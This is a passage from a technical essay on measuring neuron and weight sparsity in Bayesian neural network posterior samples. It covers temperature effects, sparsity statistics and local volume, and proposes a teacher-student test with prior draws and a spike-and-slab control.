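Most of these samplers work at a positive temperature $T$. If $T=1/\beta$ in the earlier formula $P_0(\theta)e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$, the temperature leaves the prior unchanged. A cold posterior instead raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$. With a standard Gaussian prior and $T=0.01$, the cold posterior reduces the standard deviation of an unused weight from 1 to 0.1. The temperature alone therefore raises the share of unused weights within 0.1 of zero from 8% to 68%.

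Some researchers have used cold posteriors because doing so seemed to improve predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence that cold posteriors were necessary. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the apparent benefit to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood.

Sparsity can depend on temperature even if the prior stays fixed. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's experiments, the hidden code appeared only below a certain temperature. The measurement therefore needs to be repeated at several temperatures to check that sparsity levels off as the training error approaches zero.

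Lower temperatures also make sampling harder. When Piccioli and colleagues reduced the noise, fewer chains passed the planted test within five and a half hours, whichever sampler they used. Parallel tempering can help by running chains at several temperatures and occasionally swapping their weights. If two chains have temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ and losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, a swap has probability

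$$\min\left(1,\;e^{(1/T_1-1/T_2)(L_1-L_2)}\right).$$

The warmer chains can pass through networks that fit the data badly, which lets them change the number of active neurons. Swaps between chains then carry these changes to the coldest chain.

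## What should be measured, and what would a decisive test look like?

Even exact posterior samples can look sparse by one measure and dense by another, so a test needs a statistic that fits the kind of sparsity in question. It also needs to compare the samples with networks drawn from the prior.

### Counting weights and neurons

The simplest statistic is the number of weights above a threshold. It measures only weight sparsity, and it doesn't show whether a small weight matters or a large one has no effect.

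We can find relevant neurons by removing one at a time (ablation) and measuring how much the output changes. In a two-layer network, removing neuron $i$ subtracts $a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ from the output. We can call the root mean square of this term over the data the neuron's contribution $c_i$.

Suppose one neuron contributes 1 and nine others contribute 0.1 each. The count is 10 with a threshold of 0.05 and 1 with a threshold of 0.2. The participation ratio avoids thresholds:

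$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^4}.$$

The measure equals $k$ if $k$ neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. Here it is $1.09^2/1.0009$, or 1.19. Some researchers use $c_i$ in place of $c_i^2$, which gives 3.31 for the same network, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula.

The nine small neurons can together matter a lot even when the participation ratio is only 1.19. If the ten neurons' contributions are uncorrelated and average zero, the nine supply only 8% of the output's mean square. But if all ten contributions rise and fall together, the nine supply 0.9 of a total of 1.9, or 47% of the output. Distinguishing these cases requires removing all nine at once.

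The participation ratio of an ordinary random network is also well below its number of neurons. It is roughly 30 for a network with 100 ReLU neurons, ten Gaussian inputs and Gaussian weights, even though every neuron is active. A value of 30 in a posterior sample would therefore not be evidence that the data made the network sparser.

A fixed threshold can miss relevant neurons as the student widens. If 1,000 neurons each supply 0.1% of the output, no neuron meets a 1% threshold. It is safer to remove neurons cumulatively, starting with the smallest contributions, until the output's mean square error reaches 1% of its mean square. The number of neurons left is then comparable across widths.

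### Kurtosis and effective rank

Kurtosis measures whether a few activities are much larger than the rest. One can calculate it across neurons for a single input or across inputs for a single neuron, and the two results can differ. If all 100 neurons in a layer respond only to the same one of 100 inputs, each neuron's activity has high kurtosis across inputs, but that input activates the whole layer.

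The usual kurtosis formula also subtracts the mean, which can hide the difference between sparse and dense activity. The kurtosis is 98 if one neuron in 100 has activity 1 and the rest have activity 0, and it is also 98 if 99 have activity 1 and one has activity 0. Without subtracting the mean, the values are 100 and 1.01. Either version must be calculated separately for each network, because pooling networks can produce heavy tails from differences in their overall scale.

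Effective rank counts independent patterns of activity instead of neurons. One arranges the activities in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and computes its singular values $s_j$. With $p_j=s_j/\sum_k s_k$, a common definition is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big).$$

One hundred copies of a single neuron have an effective rank of 1, even if the network uses all of them. Silent neurons can instead make the effective rank too high, because their incoming weights are usually random and their activities vary. Multiplying each neuron's column of activities by its outgoing weight removes the silent neurons from the count.

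### Accuracy after pruning

A more practical test is to delete weights and see whether the network still works. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023) did this in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, using 1,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They reordered each sample's neurons to match a reference sample, then calculated each weight's mean and standard deviation across the samples.

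Many weights had a standard deviation close to 1, the prior's value, both before and after reordering. Xiao and colleagues interpret these as weights the network doesn't need. In any single sample, these weights have ordinary sizes, so counting small weights would miss them.

A weight whose posterior is about as wide as its prior may still be necessary. In the earlier linear network of width 100, every weight had a variance of about 0.99, even though the weights together had to produce an exact sum. Deleting weights directly tests whether they are needed. Xiao and colleagues removed the most variable weights first and got the best results by combining the averaged weights of five conventionally trained networks with the standard deviations from the posterior samples.

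Their experiment is less informative about the samples. Together, the samples classified 98.4% of test images correctly, but a network with their averaged weights classified only 92.3% correctly, even after reordering, so some accuracy was lost before any pruning. To measure a sample's sparsity, one should prune that sample without averaging it with others.

Retraining after pruning changes the question again, to whether a sparse network can do the task. In *Impact of Parameter Sparsity on Stochastic Gradient MCMC Methods*, Vadera, Cobb and colleagues (2022) chose which connections to keep before sampling. Some randomly chosen patterns of connections worked as well as patterns from repeated training and pruning. The sampler couldn't restore the missing connections, so the sparsity didn't result from sampling.

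### Local volume

Local volume measures how much a trained network's weights can vary without changing its behaviour much. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines it as the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution fall within a neighbourhood of the trained weights. This neighbourhood contains the points reached by moving in a straight line from the trained weights until the network's behaviour changes by more than a tolerance.

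Their main measure of change is the KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities of the trained and altered networks. For a uniform prior, the basic estimate uses $K$ random directions $u_k$ in the $n$-dimensional weight space:

$$V\approx\frac{B_n}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r(u_k)^n.$$

Here $B_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and $r(u_k)$ is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood.

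This estimate is correct on average but nearly always far too small. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the others. A ball with the same volume has radius 10, but a line from the centre in a random direction typically reaches the edge after about 1.4 units. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about $10^{850}$.

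Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They estimate flatness from the squared-gradient averages that Adam, a common optimiser, already stores. The probability of overestimating by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$, so when two estimates for the same neighbourhood differ, the larger is almost certainly better.

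They tested the method on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image network with 3.4 million and the language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia, they estimated the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Its local volume shrank throughout training. They also trained an image network to fit its training data but fail on other images. It ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained network, although its volume had been larger until about step 30,000. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

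Any freedom in the weights increases local volume, not just unused neurons, and the local learning coefficient has the same limitation. Rescaling the weights also changes local volume. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's ten incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the volume under a uniform measure by $2^{10}/2=512$. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) address this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights in each layer.

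Volumes are comparable only if the training set is the same. Fan and colleagues found that volumes almost always shrank as they added data. When they measured volumes on a small subset of MNIST or CIFAR-10, networks trained on that subset had larger volumes than networks trained on more data, although the latter generalised much better. So a large volume doesn't reliably indicate that a network will generalise well.

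A related measure, local entropy, is the logarithm of the volume of good solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a soft version for finite networks, because requiring zero errors would count some weight settings as solutions and exclude others that are otherwise similar.

Varying one neuron's weights at a time would be more useful for measuring neuron sparsity. A neuron with 20 inputs has only 21 weights, 20 incoming and one outgoing, so the estimation problem is much smaller. If the incoming weights can move freely but the outgoing weight can't, the neuron is probably silent.

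### Correcting for rescaling, copies and rotations

Balancing each ReLU neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length removes the effect of rescaling. For example, incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0.2 become (0.6, 0.8) and 1. Two of the three weights exceed a threshold of 0.5 before balancing, and all three exceed it afterwards.

Balancing can make neuron sparsity look like weight sparsity. Suppose a nearly silent neuron has ten incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.001. Balancing reduces the incoming weights to about 0.018 each and raises the outgoing weight to about 0.056. If weights below 0.1 count as negligible, their number rises from one to eleven. A study should report the count both before and after balancing, because balancing preserves the function but changes the weights that were sampled.

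To account for duplicate neurons, one can remove a neuron and refit the remaining outgoing weights before measuring the change in the network's output. If ten identical neurons share a task equally, removing one without refitting loses a tenth of their combined output, so all ten look relevant. With refitting, nine can be removed without changing the output.

Using both counts shows what the surplus neurons do. Suppose a student with 100 neurons learns from a teacher with four equally important neurons:

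| Surplus neurons | Neurons whose removal changes the output | Participation ratio | Neurons needed after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal copies of the teacher's neurons | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Active in unrelated directions | 100 | roughly 30 | up to 100 |

The refitted count measures how many different features the function needs, so a low refitted count isn't enough to show that the network has few relevant neurons. The first count must also be low.

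In a linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation of the hidden activities, so the number of active neurons depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Effective rank is the better measure there. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary. To test whether the code is tied to individual neurons, one can apply a random rotation to the recorded activities and see how the participation ratio changes. If one of 500 neurons carries all the activity, rotation raises the ratio from 1 to about 167. If the ratio barely changes, the code has no particular connection to individual neurons.

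### A proposed test

No existing study has run the protocol proposed here, and its numbers are suggestions. The basic version uses a two-layer ReLU teacher with 20 inputs, no biases, and four equally important neurons whose input weights point in clearly different directions. The student has the same form, and each of its weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal prior probability.

Cancelling pairs of neurons are rare with 20 inputs. If the data determine the function completely, the ratio of students with one cancelling pair to students with none is roughly $N^2/3^d$ for $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs. At width 256, this ratio is about 1 for ten inputs and $2\times10^{-5}$ for 20. With ten inputs, the count of active neurons could rise with width just because wider students have more cancelling pairs.

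| Factor | Suggested values |
|---|---|
| Teacher width | 2, 4, 8 |
| Student width | 16, 64, 256 |
| Layers of weights | 2, 3, 5 |
| Training examples | 50 to 5,000 |
| Prior | Ternary; Gaussian with several variances; with and without biases |
| Targets | Class labels; real numbers with a small tolerance |
| Output scaling | Lazy; feature-learning |

The test needs every combination of student width and number of examples, but the other factors can vary one at a time. Output scaling doesn't change the sign of the output, so it has no effect if the only requirement is correct class labels. One can instead test scaling with real-valued targets and Gaussian weights.

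For each setting, the study would compare four groups:

- **Prior draws** use the same architecture and inputs but ignore the labels.
- **Posterior samples** come from several chains, some started at sparse networks and some at dense ones, after the sampler has passed the checks in the previous section.
- **Gradient-trained networks** fit the same examples, with and without weight decay.
- **Spike-and-slab samples** use a prior that explicitly favours few active neurons.

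The prior draws are needed because a ReLU network can have many inactive neurons before it is fitted to any labels. Suppose all inputs share a large common component, as images with the same background do, and this component affects a neuron's weighted sum five times as strongly as the differences between inputs. If both effects are Gaussian, about 31% of neurons in the prior draws are inactive on every one of 100 inputs. If 31% are also inactive in posterior samples, fitting the labels has not increased that fraction. The effect of conditioning on the labels is the difference between posterior samples and prior draws, measured with the same inputs, threshold and statistic.

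A further comparison would shuffle the teacher's labels among the inputs. The student still has to fit the labels, but they no longer match the narrow teacher's outputs. If the sampled networks are just as sparse as with the real labels, their sparsity doesn't come from the teacher's structure.

### A prior that should produce sparsity

The spike-and-slab samples are a positive control. If a study can't detect sparsity even with a prior designed to produce it, failing to find sparsity in ordinary posterior samples is only weak evidence that it is absent.

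*Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (Polson and Ročková, 2018) analyses such a prior for deep ReLU networks. Each weight is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 (the slab). The probability of having $s$ nonzero weights is proportional to $e^{-\lambda_s s}$, and for a given $s$, all ways to place them are equally probable. The width is also random, with a prior that makes very wide networks improbable.

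One theorem shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior probability that a network exceeds certain limits on width and number of nonzero weights goes to zero. These limits are close to the best choice for a target function of a given smoothness, and the prior can be set without knowing that smoothness. But the limits grow with the amount of data, so the theorem doesn't predict that a student network trained on the outputs of a four-neuron teacher will use exactly four neurons.

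The proof also shows that the sparsity comes from the prior, which gives networks above the limits so little probability that no plausible fit to the data can make up for it. This property is suitable for a positive control, but it isn't evidence that a uniform prior would have the same effect.

Polson and Ročková note that their prior removes single connections rather than whole neurons. For this test, it would be better to give each neuron an on-off switch that sets its outgoing weights to zero. With $k$ neurons on, a suitable probability for each pattern of switches is

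$$P(\text{pattern})\propto\frac{e^{-\lambda k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

Dividing by the number of patterns keeps the preference for small $k$ the same at every width. If each neuron were instead switched on independently with probability 5%, the expected number of active neurons would rise from about 3 at width 64 to 13 at width 256, and the control would appear to grow as the student got wider.

With enough examples and a moderate $\lambda$, the control should settle at about four relevant neurons at every width. If it doesn't, the sampler or the statistic has failed.

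### Rival predictions

The test would measure how the number of relevant neurons changes as the student widens. It could stay near the teacher's width, grow in proportion to the student's width as in the prior, or grow more slowly. The table uses growth with the square root of the width as an example of the last possibility:

| Student width | Stays at teacher's width | Grows with the square root | Proportional, as in the prior | Labels needed before four active neurons could be typical |
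|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 11 | at least 11 |
| 64 | 4 | 16 | 43 | at least 79 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 | 171 | at least 375 |

The last column follows from the earlier bound that conditioning can raise a property's probability by at most a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of fitting the data. At width 256, the prior probability that at most four outgoing weights are nonzero is about $2^{-374}$. Such networks can dominate the posterior only if $p$ is at least as small. That takes 375 labels if each label halves $p$, and more if the network can already predict some labels, since these reduce $p$ by less.

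Widening the student with a fixed training set would give a misleading answer. As a ternary network widens, the prior probability that it fits a fixed set of labels normally levels off above zero, while the prior probability that its share of nonzero outgoing weights is far from two thirds keeps falling exponentially. At a large enough width, posterior samples must therefore have nearly the same share of nonzero outgoing weights as prior samples, whatever teacher produced the labels. The number of relevant neurons can stay constant only if the number of training examples increases with the student's width.

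The same argument doesn't apply to the feature-learning prior, because the probability of fitting real-valued targets falls exponentially as the network widens. Under that prior, a constant number of relevant neurons is possible even with a fixed training set.

A plot of the count against width on logarithmic axes would have a slope of 0 if the count is constant, 1/2 if it grows with the square root and 1 if it is proportional. These results would count against each view:

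- **The count stays near the teacher's width.** The evidence against this would be a clearly positive slope when test error is near zero and adding examples no longer changes the count.
- **The count grows as in the prior.** A slope well below 1 would contradict this, provided that sparse and dense starting points lead to the same count and there are enough examples at every width.
- **The count lies between the two.** This view must name a slope in advance, since almost any result would otherwise fit it. The estimate by Rubin and colleagues gives 1/2 for specialised neurons with bounded activity under lazy scaling. A slope near 0 or 1 in that setting would count against it.

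The answer could differ between settings. If the count stays constant with ternary weights but rises with Gaussian weights, that would suggest that exact zeros in the prior are responsible. If the count rises but the rise disappears after refitting, that would suggest copies, as the Dirichlet result of Kobialka and colleagues predicts. If the count is constant only for gradient-trained networks, the optimiser is the likely cause.

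### What published work has already done

Existing studies have carried out several parts of this protocol:

| Study | Relevant part | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rügamer | Samples students of 5 to 40 neurons with a five-neuron teacher | Chains start at trained networks; no neurons removed |
| Kobialka and colleagues | Look for redundant neurons at several widths | Exclude inactive neurons; no comparison with a teacher's width |
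| Van Meegen and Sompolinsky | Count outlier neurons under feature-learning scaling | Bulk neurons not removed from samples |
| Mingard | Samples with and without a penalty on nonzero weights | Student width fixed in those runs |
| Pakman and colleagues | Compare sampled and trained networks at two widths | Measure accuracy; weights can't be zero |
| Xiao and colleagues | Prune weights using posterior samples | One width; no known teacher |
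| Polson and Ročková | Prove a sparsity result for a spike-and-slab prior | No posterior samples |

Buzaglo and colleagues provide the theory for narrow teachers, but their only sampling experiment on sparsity used linear diagonal networks. None of these studies removes neurons from posterior samples and tracks how many remain as the student widens, with draws from the prior and a sparse prior for comparison.

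A small change to the method of Pakman and colleagues could provide a good first test. With ternary weights, their random walk could track the number of nonzero outgoing weights instead of test accuracy. This would count the networks that fit the data at every level of neuron sparsity, including levels that an ordinary chain would rarely visit.

The basic student of width 256 has 5,376 weights, compared with at least 76,000 in their networks, so each step should take less compute. One could also check the estimate before conditioning on the labels, because the number of ternary networks with exactly $k$ nonzero outgoing weights is $\binom{N}{k}2^k3^{Nd}$.
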